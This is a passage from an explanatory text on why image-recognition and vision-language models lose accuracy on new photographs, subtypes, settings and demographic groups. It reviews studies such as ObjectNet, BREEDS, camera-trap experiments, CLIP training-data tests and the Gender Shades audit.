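This correction does not apply to CIFAR-10.1, because Recht and colleagues did not match its pictures by workers' votes. They also asked people to label CIFAR-10 pictures. On average, people did about as well on the new pictures that the models most often mislabeled as on the original ones.

### Chairs on their sides

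A test set that closely replicates an older one also reproduces its regularities. In ImageNet, for example, most chairs stand upright in rooms where chairs are usually found. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to remove such regularities. They asked crowd workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, and randomly assigned the object's orientation, the background and the viewpoint. The resulting test set has 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

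Barbu and colleagues tested six networks from 2012 to 2018 on new photographs of the shared categories. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. The shared categories are only slightly harder than the average ImageNet category, so the choice of categories explains little of the gap. The new photographs are easier in one respect, since most objects are near the centre with nothing in front of them. Newer networks did better than older ones on both ImageNet and the new photographs, but a large gap remained.

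Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that comparing ImageNet and ObjectNet scores mixed two tasks. ImageNet pictures usually show one object from close up, while ObjectNet pictures show a room with several things in it. A network gets no credit for naming the table if the labelled object is the teapot on top of it. Borji drew boxes around the target objects in all 18,574 photographs of the shared categories and gave the networks only the contents of the boxes.

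Accuracy rose 10 to 15 points above the figures published by Barbu and colleagues. Borji's own code had scored lower than theirs on the full photographs, and the gain over those lower scores was 20 to 30 points. For bananas, one network's accuracy went from 27% to 70%. Borji calculated that even a gain of 25 points over the best published result would not close the gap with ImageNet. He also found many photographs that people struggle to recognise, so a perfect score is not a fair target.

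Clutter therefore accounts for part of the drop, and odd poses, backgrounds and viewpoints probably account for much of the rest. The cropped figure is the better guide for a camera fixed above a bakery counter, which photographs one pastry on a plain surface. A household robot has to find the teapot before it can name it, so the uncropped figure is more relevant there.

### Accuracy on the line

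In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether the straight lines found by Recht and colleagues were peculiar to copied test sets. They used more than 3,000 trained models and several kinds of distribution shift. For each shift, they drew a chart in which each point is one model, with held-out accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the shifted photographs on the vertical axis.

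They used the probit scale for both axes, which spreads out the scores near 100%. It replaces each accuracy with the position on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, two models in the CIFAR-10 table above each lose just under 0.45. The random-features model goes from 1.06 to 0.62 and the best network from 2.14 to 1.70, although the first lost 12.5 percentage points of accuracy and the second lost 2.9.

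Recht and colleagues had proposed a small model that would produce this pattern. Each model has a skill s, and the difficulty of the pictures in a test set follows a bell curve with average μ and spread σ. If the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty, through the same bell curve, then

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ converts a position on the probit scale back into an accuracy. A test set with a higher μ and the same spread moves every model down by an equal distance on that scale. In ordinary percentages the weaker models then lose more points, so the slope is above 1 even if better models have no special resistance to new photographs. Recht and colleagues offered this as an illustration and warned against taking it for the true explanation.

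Miller and colleagues found very close fits. R², the share of the variation in one score that the line accounts for, was 0.995 for 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.1 and 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNetV2. It was 0.984 for satellite images, where models were trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013 and tested on pictures from 2016 to 2018 of the world region where they scored worst. The fit was looser for photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, with an R² of 0.88 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for those that were not.

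Old and new methods fell on the same CIFAR-10 line relating accuracy on the original test to accuracy on new photographs. So did networks trained on anything from 1% to 80% of the training set. More photographs from the same source moved a network up the line but not above it. At the bakery, extra photographs from the original shops would improve accuracy on familiar pastries at a new till, but the gap between the two places would shrink only as much as the line predicts.

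These results partly justify using the held-out test to choose between models. The total variation bound only limits how far a model's accuracy can move, so two models could swap ranks within the limit. They rarely do on shifts where the old and new accuracies follow a line, so the model with the best held-out score is usually also the best on the new photographs. But a model's new score can't be calculated from its held-out score alone, because each shift has its own line. A ResNet that scored 93.5% on the old CIFAR-10 test, for example, scored 85.2% on the new one. To draw the line for a new setting, a developer needs several models and labelled photographs from that setting.

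*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate accuracy on shifted photographs without labeling them. It compares how often two networks give the same answer on the original photographs and on the shifted ones. Where networks' accuracies on the two sets lie on a line, their rates of agreement do too, with a similar slope, so the slope can be estimated without labels. The method depends on accuracy following a line. It would also be little help where models make the same mistake, as several might by labeling a custard tart a cheese Danish.

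### Tissue from another hospital

The pattern fails badly on Camelyon17, a collection of small images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals. The model must decide whether an image contains tumour tissue. The labels are the same everywhere, but hospitals stain and scan their samples differently. Miller and colleagues trained many models on some of the hospitals and tested them on one left out of training. Among models with 95% held-out accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to about 95%.

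Random starting weights, which D'Amour and colleagues varied, don't fully explain this spread, because it remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each type of model over ten training runs. Training the models on ImageNet first didn't restore the line. Strongly altering the training images, for instance in colour, narrowed the spread but didn't remove it. One suspected cause is that images from the same slide resemble one another, so a large test set holds much less independent information than its size suggests. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by building a test set from altered copies of a few pictures, and the scores on shifted pictures became more scattered.

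Even simple noise can break the straight-line relationship. When the researchers added random noise independently to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, R² fell to 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, R² was 0.93. The researchers had predicted such a difference from a mathematical model in which straight lines appear only if the shift preserves the overall pattern of variation in the data. A developer usually can't tell beforehand whether the shift to a new hospital or shop meets that condition.

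*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the relationship can reverse, so that models with higher held-out accuracy do worse on shifted data. It is enough for the training data to contain errors and for the input to have many nuisance features, which are details unrelated to the label. For example, if the bakery's staff labelled some croissants as buns, a flexible model could reproduce those mistakes by relying on creases in the tray paper. This might do little harm in the original shops and a lot in a shop with different trays. The paper proved a lower limit on the error under shift for linear models, which add up weighted features. The proof shows that a reversal can occur, but not how often it does in practice.

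Training on other data can also move a model off the line. Miller and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 pictures, without training them on CIFAR-10, and restricted their answers to the ten categories. These networks fell on a separate line, with a smaller drop in accuracy from the original test to a rebuilt one. Their training gave them no advantage on the original CIFAR-10 pictures, so the difference suggests that part of the usual drop comes from learning patterns specific to one source. They still lost some accuracy, so the rebuilt test was probably also somewhat harder for them.

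### Vision-language models

Many newer systems, such as vision-language models, have no fixed list of labels. A vision-language model learns from images together with text, and a user can ask it in words whether a photograph contains a bicycle. Its developers often keep the training data secret, so an outside researcher can't easily be sure that newly collected photographs are new to the model.

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, got around this by looking for familiar objects that models are likely to have learned poorly, namely those at the margin of a scene or in an unusual form. They started from four public collections of everyday photographs and street scenes in which people had already labelled the objects. Two older image-and-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, then rated how well each photograph matched the name of each object in it. *OODBench* flagged an object as difficult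 if its rating was very low or if a wrong name got a higher rating than the right one.

The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 18,000 of them about objects that both models flagged and 22,000 about objects that only one flagged. For each object there are two questions, one asking whether the photograph contains it and one asking whether it does *not*. A model that always answers yes therefore scores 50%. Lin and colleagues tested ten vision-language models, including these:

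| Model | Ordinary objects | Flagged by one model | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Across all ten, accuracy was 22 to 33 percentage points lower on the objects that both models had flagged than on ordinary ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not always help. It raised Gemini's score on the flagged objects from 63.5% to 73.5%, but lowered GPT-4o's score on ordinary objects from 92.0% to 78.1%.

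The drops are this large partly because of how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They picked objects that are hard for two recognition models, and many of the same objects will probably be hard for other models. Selection also mattered for ImageNet, where Recht and colleagues could move scores by 14 points with a different filter. Lin and colleagues tried using other models to flag hard objects in one of the four collections, and the accuracy of the four systems they retested changed by no more than about 2 points. But all the flagging models work by matching images to text, so they may share a weakness that this check would miss. The drop is best read as a measure of how these systems do on difficult views of common objects, not of how often such views occur.

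The results also come from an earlier generation of systems. One of the tests used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which stronger models have since replaced. OODBench adds to the older experiments by showing that broad training on images and text had not made common objects easy to recognize in every setting, even though a model such as GPT-4o may have seen some of these public photographs in training.

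### What makes a photograph hard

All of these experiments found lower accuracy on new photographs, even though the categories were familiar. A bakery's image recognition system could therefore become less accurate in a new shop that sells the same products. The published drops range from 3 percentage points for the best CIFAR-10 model to more than 40 on ObjectNet, so it is hard to guess from them how much accuracy the bakery would lose.

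The experiments are much less informative about the cause. Recht and colleagues could use the workers' votes to predict which pictures would be hard, but they couldn't say what made them hard. They named small objects, colour filters and unusual poses as candidates for later study. ObjectNet provides more evidence because it records the object's rotation, background and viewpoint for each photograph, so a researcher can, for example, compare a network's accuracy on upright and overturned chairs.

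The network may fail on overturned chairs because it saw too few of them in training, in which case adding some would help. Or an overturned chair may show fewer of the features that identify a chair, so that it would remain difficult after any amount of training. A new test set can't distinguish between these explanations, because the networks being compared all learned from however many overturned chairs ImageNet happened to contain. The researcher would have to train one network with overturned chairs and another without them, then test both on the same photographs.

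## Experiments that leave subtypes, settings or categories out of training

Researchers can test whether a gap in the training data causes a failure by creating the gap themselves. For example, they can remove the photographs of polar bears from the training data and use them for testing. They then know what the training data lacks, and can compare the network with one that was trained on such photographs.

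### New breeds of a known animal

In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) used ImageNet to test networks on subtypes left out of training. They merged many of its 1,000 categories, such as "bloodhound" and "papillon", into broader ones, such as "dog". They then randomly assigned half of the subtypes in each broad category to training and half to testing. In one task, the network learned "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese, then had to label Great Pyrenees and papillons. It learned "bear" from sloth bears and American black bears, then had to label polar bears and brown bears. The correct label for each test photograph was one of the broad categories used in training.

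ImageNet arranges its categories in a hierarchy taken from WordNet, a database of word meanings. WordNet groups umbrellas with roofs because both are coverings. Santurkar and colleagues rearranged the hierarchy by hand so that the members of each group looked alike. The training and test photographs both came from ImageNet, so differences in how people collected them could not explain a drop in accuracy, although such differences partly explained the drop on ImageNetV2.

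They created four tasks this way. These are the results for a ResNet-50, with 95% margins of at most about 2.4 points:

| Task | Subtypes seen in training | New subtypes | New subtypes after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 broad categories, such as "mammal" | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| 30 narrower categories, such as "carnivore" | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| 17 categories of living things | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
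| 26 categories of objects | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

Accuracy was 29 to 46 points lower on unseen subtypes. The invented bakery model's 60% accuracy on unseen subtypes would be close to the best of these four results.

Some of the new subtypes are odd members of their category. The network learned "timepiece" from digital watches and stopwatches, and the test included parking meters. It learned "fruit" from strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples, and the test included acorns and ears of corn. If people couldn't put these in the right category either, the drop would reveal little about the network.

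Santurkar and colleagues therefore gave crowd workers a similar task. Each worker saw 20 photographs from each of two unnamed categories, then sorted 12 new photographs into the two groups. The workers were only slightly less accurate on new subtypes than on familiar ones, and in two of the four tasks the difference was within the margin of error. The best network, limited to the same choice between two categories, was more accurate than the workers on familiar subtypes but less accurate on new ones.

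The comparison favours people in one respect, because a worker who sees 20 bloodhounds and Pekinese can recognise them as dogs without being told and has seen other breeds before, while the network in these experiments had only its training photographs. The human result shows that the new subtypes visibly belong to their categories, but not that a person who had only ever seen two breeds would do as well.

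The earlier layers of a network turn a photograph into features, which are numbers that indicate patterns such as fur or a curved edge. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight for each label and adds up the results. For the last column of the table, Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the last layer, using labelled photographs of the new subtypes. This recovered between 58% and 81% of the lost accuracy. So the network already had many of the features it needed to recognise a papillon as a dog, but it had learned the weights from other breeds.

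They also trained networks from the start on the new subtypes. These networks were more accurate on the same test photographs than the networks with a retrained last layer. The type of network was also the same, so accuracy depended on whether the subtypes had been in the training set.

The size of the loss also depended on how different the missing subtypes were. Santurkar and colleagues chose some splits so that the training and test subtypes were closely related, and others so that they were more distant, rather than splitting them at random. Accuracy on familiar subtypes stayed about the same, but accuracy on new subtypes was considerably lower when they were more distant from those in training. Similarly, a bakery's system might have less trouble with a slightly longer croissant than with a straight one.

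### Animals at new camera locations

A training set can include every kind of object but lack the settings in which they will later be photographed. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) studied this problem with camera traps, which biologists fix in one spot to photograph passing animals. Heat or motion triggers the camera, so no photographer chooses the angle or waits for better light. The background at each spot hardly changes between photographs.

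The researchers used 57,868 photographs from cameras at 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 animal categories such as coyote, bobcat and bird. Because all the cameras were in one region, the species were largely the same everywhere. The researchers trained on photographs from ten locations and tested on photographs from nine others, picked at random. They used the last location to decide when to stop training.

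The researchers also needed a test set from the ten familiar locations. They trained on photographs from even-numbered days and tested on those from odd-numbered days. Splitting the data at a single date would have introduced seasonal differences in vegetation and animals between the two sets.

An Inception network, first trained on ImageNet, mislabelled 19.1% of the animal photographs at familiar locations and 41.0% at new ones. Biologists often identify a blurred animal by looking at other frames from the same visit, so Beery and colleagues also tried counting a sequence as correct if the network labelled any frame in it correctly. The error rates fell to 14.9% and 28.7%, but the rate at new locations was still almost double the rate at familiar ones. The mix of species was similar across the two groups of locations, so a change in how often each animal appeared probably didn't cause the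 gap.

### How a background becomes a shortcut

Suppose one of these cameras faces a white boulder and photographs mostly bobcats. Training gives more influence to any feature that raises the probability of "bobcat" for those photographs. The cat's spotted coat helps, but at night it may be blurred or hidden behind a bush. The boulder is in the same part of every frame, and relying on it reduces the training penalty just as much as relying on the coat.

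If every bobcat in the training set stands in front of the boulder and no other animal does, no training photograph shows one without the other. A network that detects boulders would then score the same as one that detects bobcats, both in training and on a held-out test from the same camera, just as the bakery models scored the same whether they relied on a croissant's outline or its layers. At a new location without the boulder, the boulder detector cannot recognize a bobcat.

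The camera traps made such shortcuts possible because each location had its own mix of species. Beery and colleagues tested the effect of the background by cropping each photograph to a box around the animal. Errors fell to 8.1% at familiar locations and 19.6% at new ones, which roughly halved the original gap of 22 percentage points.

Backgrounds can't account for all of that reduction, because cropping also makes a distant animal larger in the image. On cropped images, the network still made 2.4 times as many errors at new locations as at familiar ones, compared with 2.2 times on whole photographs. The cropped box still includes some ground and bushes around the animal, and the cameras differed in their lighting, with some using infrared and others a white flash. The experiment shows that new locations increase errors, but not how much of the increase comes from the background.

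Beery and colleagues also give a simpler example, in which a commercial recognition service labels three photographs of cows. The service's top label for a cow in an alpine pasture was "cow", with 99% confidence. Its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". These results would be easy to explain if most training photographs of cows included grass, but three photographs are too few to show how often such failures happen.

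Researchers can control the background more tightly by making the pictures themselves. To create a dataset called Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2020). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of land birds appear on land. A rule that looked only at the scene would therefore be right 95% of the time. But it would be wrong about every duck in a forest, and its accuracy would be 50% on a test set where half the birds were on the wrong background.

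Training on the 5% of mismatched pictures pushes the network somewhat towards using the bird itself, and there would be no such push if every bobcat sat by the boulder. But these pictures add little to the total penalty, and a network can remove what they add by memorising them.

Moving a camera trap to another part of the world can bring in new animals as well as new backgrounds. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, wrote that accuracy sometimes "falls off catastrophically" in a new region for both reasons. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) deliberately combined the two changes, using a test region whose species only partly matched those in training. *WildIng* (2026) used the photographs from the American Southwest, and others from the African savanna, to test a new model on changes of region.

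### Concepts withheld from a vision-language model

A classifier with a closed set of labels predictably fails to identify a category left out of its training, because it has no label for it. Leaving out a category is more informative with a vision-language model, which can produce any word its language part contains.

Developers often build such a model from two networks they have already trained separately. One turns a photograph into features, and the other is a language model. A smaller network between them, called an adapter, converts the image features into a form the language model can process along with words. The developers then train the combination on photographs paired with text. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) removed certain concepts from this last stage only.

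For their largest experiment they used LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion weights. LLaVA normally gets its image features from CLIP, a network that learned from pictures with captions. Gideoni and colleagues replaced CLIP with a network that had learned only to sort ImageNet photographs into categories and had never received any text. They withheld 15 concepts:

- zebra, banana, pizza, umbrella and toothbrush
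- broccoli, microwave, strawberry, castle and envelope
- violin, tractor, flamingo, printer and volcano

All 15 are ImageNet categories, so the image network could already tell them apart. The language model could already answer questions such as "What horse-like animal has black and white stripes?" The only thing missing was training that connected pictures of zebras with the word "zebra".

The researchers trained three versions of the model, each without five of the concepts. To remove zebras, they deleted every pair whose text contained the word. They also deleted every pair whose picture CLIP rated as similar to "a photo of a zebra", in case someone had captioned a zebra as a giraffe. The deletions never removed more than 9% of the data. They then showed the models about 100 photographs of each concept and asked, "What is in this image?" An answer counted as correct if it included the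 concept's name.

They ran the same test on two smaller systems, withholding only the first five concepts. One system wrote captions, and the other chose the best match for a photograph from 1,000 short texts.

| System | Trained without the concepts | Trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Matching photographs to text, 210 million weights | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Writing captions, 210 million weights | 1.2% | 84.0% |
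| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion weights | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The 95% interval for LLaVA was 11.9% to 32.8% without the concepts and 80.0% to 94.1% with them. Its wrong answers were often close. It described one zebra as "a black and white striped giraffe", some bananas as two peeled oranges, and a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust.

Guessing from the scene explained little of LLaVA's 21.5% score. A description of a bathroom is likely to mention a toothbrush whether or not there is one, so Gideoni and colleagues also asked LLaVA for only the main object, in a few words. It still scored 19.6%.

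Leaks in the filter are a more likely explanation. In an early run, the researchers searched for "toothbrush" but not "tooth brush", so about 20 pairs stayed in the training data, and the model recognised toothbrushes much more often. When they filtered the pictures more strictly, accuracy on the withheld concepts fell to about half. The true figure for a model with no examples at all could therefore be lower than 21.5%. The researchers could not rule out that the larger model was also somewhat better at making the connection by itself.

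There was some reason to expect the models to cope. Earlier research on translation had found that a simple conversion from English word features to Spanish ones also worked for words that were not used to fit it. The method relies on the two languages having the same internal relations. Suppose the features for "zebra" are the sum of the features for "horse" and "stripes" in both the image network and the language model. A linear adapter T is one for which converting a sum gives the sum of the conversions, so

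T(zebra) = T(horse) + T(stripes)

An adapter that had learned only horses and stripes would then convert zebras correctly too. Gideoni and colleagues proved that a linear adapter can match every concept exactly only if all such relations among the image features also hold among the text features.

They doubt that images and text share enough of these relations. They collected pictures for 15,455 analogies, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". For each analogy, they calculated where the fourth item should be and checked whether the correct item was among the ten nearest to that point. Text networks succeeded more than 75% of the time, and image networks less than 45%. This supports their explanation only loosely, because it shows that many relations in text don't hold in images, whereas an adapter from images to text needs the relations in images to hold in text.

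Whatever the explanation, the model could not name most of the withheld objects, though it could name them when the same training included them. But this model's image network had never learned from text. An ordinary LLaVA might do better with a concept missing from the last stage of training, because its image network, CLIP, would already have learned from captioned pictures of it.

### Recognition without labelled examples

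Systems like CLIP provide the strongest objection to blaming incomplete training data. When a user gives CLIP a list of categories it was not trained to sort, it often sorts photographs into them correctly. Researchers call this zero-shot recognition because the user supplies no labelled photographs of the categories.

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, which convert pictures and phrases into lists of numbers of the same length. Training on captioned pictures from the web adjusts both networks so that each picture's numbers end up close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To use CLIP at the bakery, the owner would type "a photo of a custard tart" and a similar phrase for every other product. CLIP would then choose the phrase whose numbers are closest to the photograph's. To add a product, the owner would only need to type one more phrase.

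CLIP has no fixed list of labels, but it may not recognise things that were absent from its training. "Zero-shot" means that the user provided no examples. CLIP could still have been trained on custard tarts, because the web has many captioned photographs of them. To find out what CLIP does without such photographs, researchers have to look at its training data.

In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues compared several possible reasons why CLIP loses less accuracy than older networks on unusual test sets. They concluded that the content of its training data was responsible, rather than its use of captions, its training method or the number of pictures. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), by Udandarao and colleagues, compared how often concepts occur in such data with how well models recognise them. Each equal step up in accuracy required multiplying the number of examples, so models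 would poorly recognise concepts that are rare on the web. But frequency might go together with other things, such as how distinctive an object looks, so removing pictures and training again is a more direct test.

### Drawings in CLIP's training data

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of leaving drawings out of training. Networks trained on ImageNet, which is almost entirely photographs, had done badly on sketches, paintings and clip art of the same objects, while CLIP had done well. CLIP might have learned features from its varied photographs that were general enough to recognize a sketch of a dog easily, or it might have seen many sketches in training.

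Some of the same researchers had investigated this in 2023 by deleting training pictures that closely resembled those in the test sets. CLIP still did well, which seemed to suggest that it had learned general features. But deleting near-copies of the test sketches left all other sketches in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined the reduced collection and found that at least 6.4% of its 187 million pictures, or about 12 million, were drawings or similar images.

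The researchers set out to remove the whole style from the training data. They started with a public collection of about 200 million captioned web pictures, which gives results similar to those of the larger collection it comes from. They labelled 19,000 of these pictures by hand as photographs, drawings or unclear, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They labelled mainly by texture, counting pictures with fine, realistic texture as photographs and those with flat or simplified texture as drawings.

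The classifiers assigned a picture to a style only at confidence levels that made them right 98% of the time on pictures set aside for checking. This left 57 million photographs and 16 million drawings, with uncertain pictures in neither group. The drawings made up at least 7.9% of the web collection, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. Several test sets of drawings also contained photographs, which the researchers removed.

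CLIP trained only on the 57 million photographs did clearly worse on drawings than CLIP trained in the usual way. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles came from training on those styles. At 98% precision, up to about a million of the 57 million pictures might not have been clear photographs. Any drawings among them would have helped the model, so the drop in performance with no drawings at all could be slightly larger.

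The photograph-only collection was also less than a third the size of the original. If Alex Fang and colleagues were right that the number of pictures matters little for this kind of robustness, the smaller size is unlikely to be the main cause. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of photographs and drawings, and found that training on one style helps somewhat with the other. A missing style therefore lowers accuracy but doesn't eliminate it, much like the missing breeds in the ImageNet experiments.

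A model trained on web-scale data can name far more things than a bakery's own classifier can, largely because its training data includes more of them. That data covers custard tarts well, but not a pastry that one chain invented last month under a name that appears in no caption.

### Rare categories in newer models

Even in a collection of billions of pictures, many kinds of objects appear only rarely. In *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026) attribute the poor results of vision-language models on uncommon objects to the rarity of those objects in the training data. In their example, LLaVA mistakes a clearly visible bollard for a traffic light, which is more common on streets.

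*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested models with increasingly specific questions about photographs of birds. InternVL3, an open model, was right 99.8% of the time when it had to tell a bird from, for example, an insect. Its accuracy fell to 90.8% between groups of related species, such as albatrosses and gulls, and to 61.2% between closely related species, such as the black-footed and the Laysan albatross. On yes-or-no questions about the species, it scored 62.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Other models showed a similar decline.

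Similar species are harder for anyone to tell apart, so this decline alone is weak evidence about training data. For better evidence, Yu and colleagues compared accuracy across species. They asked LLaVA yes-or-no questions about each bird species, half with the correct name and half with the name of another bird. Accuracy was nearly 90% for some species and about 30% for others. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model tended to attach the wrong names to the species with the lowest scores.

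To test whether the low-scoring birds were simply the hardest to recognise, Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA further on a set in which every species appeared equally often. It then did well on all of them, so the uneven scores had come from what the model had learned before.

It is less clear which part of the earlier training was responsible. Yu and colleagues searched the data used to train LLaVA on pictures with text and found that these species were almost absent, even those LLaVA recognised well. They suggest that the differences came mainly from the language model, which had been trained on more text about some birds than others.

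Yu and colleagues found another sign of missing names when they tested models on specialised pictures. They trained a simple last layer on the image features of several models, as Santurkar and colleagues had done with new breeds. On a collection of remote-sensing images, this layer identified the correct category 94.8% of the time with LLaVA's features and 96.0% with those of Qwen3-VL, a newer model. When the complete models had to pick the right name from a set of options, LLaVA scored 60.3% and Qwen3-VL 71.3%. On skin conditions, the layer trained on LLaVA's features scored 81.3%, and the complete LLaVA model scored 41.8%.

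The simple layer had an advantage because it trained on labelled examples from the same collection, while the complete models did not. Its success with those examples shows that the features were good enough to separate the categories and that a modest number of labels was enough to name them. Further training on specialised pictures also substantially improved the complete models' answers, which fits Yu and colleagues' view that such concepts are scarce in the original training data.

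The pattern was reversed with ordinary aircraft. Qwen2.5-VL picked the right name from the options 94.8% of the time, while a simple layer trained on its features scored only 62.1%, though the layer had the harder task of choosing among all the aircraft types at once. A developer who wants to fill a gap has to find out whether the model lacks the name or the features that distinguish one aircraft from another, because adding one would not supply the other.

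## Accuracy measured on under-represented people, countries and hospitals

A hospital or police force that buys a recognition system usually can't remove photographs from the training data and retrain it. But it can test the finished system on separate groups of people or places and compare the results. This shows which groups the system serves badly, but it is weaker evidence about the cause than retraining would be. Groups may also differ in photograph quality, label accuracy or how common a disease is, and the system's threshold for a positive result can affect the comparison too.

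### Gender classifiers and skin type

Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photographs, was for years the standard test of face recognition. By one estimate, 77.5% of its faces were male and 83.5% were White. In 2014, one research team reported 97.35% accuracy on it without giving separate figures for any demographic group.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, examined two newer test sets, IJB-A and Adience. They graded one photograph of each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin from type I, the lightest, to type VI. They counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The US government had released IJB-A as a geographically diverse collection, but 79.6% of its 500 people had lighter skin. Lighter-skinned men made up 59.4% and darker-skinned women 4.4%. In Adience, 86.2% had lighter skin.

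Buolamwini and Gebru then built a more balanced test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of it. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial programs that label a face "male" or "female". These were their error rates:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
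|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

(The 6.0% for Face++ on lighter-skinned women may be a misprint, since the paper's totals imply about 9.8%.)

The overall figure depends heavily on who is in the test set. If Microsoft's error rate for each group had stayed the same on a test set with the make-up of IJB-A, its overall error rate would have been

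0.044 × 20.8 + 0.160 × 6.0 + 0.202 × 1.7 + 0.594 × 0.0 = 2.2%

The 2.2% error rate is about a third of the 6.3% the program scored on the parliamentarians. A buyer who saw only the 2.2% would not have known that the program was wrong about one darker-skinned woman in five.

Buolamwini and Gebru knew which groups were scarce in the usual tests, but they could not tell which were scarce in the companies' training data, because none of the companies' documentation mentioned it. They suggested that darker skin might be correlated with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data, but they could not check this.

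### Photographs, thresholds and a second audit

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and varied less in pose, so poor photographs might have caused the errors. To test this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African members, whose portraits had the most consistent lighting and pose. Among these members, the error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. Microsoft and Face++ made no errors on the 91 members with lighter skin.

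Only about 27 of these South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so a score of no errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%. For the roughly 154 darker-skinned women, Microsoft's true error rate was probably at least 18%. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from chance or from differences between parliaments' photographers. The comparison can't rule out an effect of camera settings, though. Camera makers often tune their defaults to lighter skin, so the same camera in the same room may record less detail in a darker face.

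Another possible cause is the cut-off score at which a gender classifier switches its answer from "male" to "female". Face++ mislabelled 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, so a different cut-off might have evened out its errors by getting more women right and more men wrong. The cut-off can't fully explain the results for Microsoft and IBM, whose classifiers did worse on both darker-skinned women and darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned people of the same sex. Moving a cut-off lowers one kind of error only by raising the other, so these two classifiers were also worse at telling the sexes apart when the skin was darker.

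Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three programs on the same portraits after the companies had updated their software. Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, Face++'s from 34.5% to 4.1%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did about as badly as the other three companies had in 2017. Their error rates on darker-skinned women were 31.4% and 22.5%, compared with 8.7% and 6.6% overall.

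The second audit used the same portraits, so it is good evidence that the image quality was high enough for a program to get nearly all of them right. It is weaker evidence about training data, because the error rates don't show what the companies changed. They might have added photographs of darker-skinned women, adjusted a classification cut-off or done both. They also knew by then which test they had failed, so they could have tuned their programs to it.

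### False matches between strangers

Face recognition compares photographs with each other, whereas gender classification assigns each one a label from a fixed list. A face recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates a similarity score for two lists. If the score reaches a threshold, the program reports that the photographs show the same person. The error is called a false negative when the program fails to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive when it matches photographs of two different people.

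The people a program compares are usually not in its training data, so it must learn features that distinguish one person from another. A program trained on few images of East Asian women may have learned few of the features that distinguish them, much as the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks did not have to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has tested face recognition programs for many years, used 18.27 million images in a 2019 study. When comparing pairs of photographs, most programs produced more false positives for Asian and African American faces than for White ones, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Some programs developed in Asia did not show this large difference between Asian and White faces. Every program received the same photographs, so poor photographs of Asian people can't explain why only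 some programs showed the difference. Training data could explain it if developers in Asia used more Asian faces. NIST treated this as a possibility to investigate, because developers submit finished programs and don't have to disclose how they trained them.

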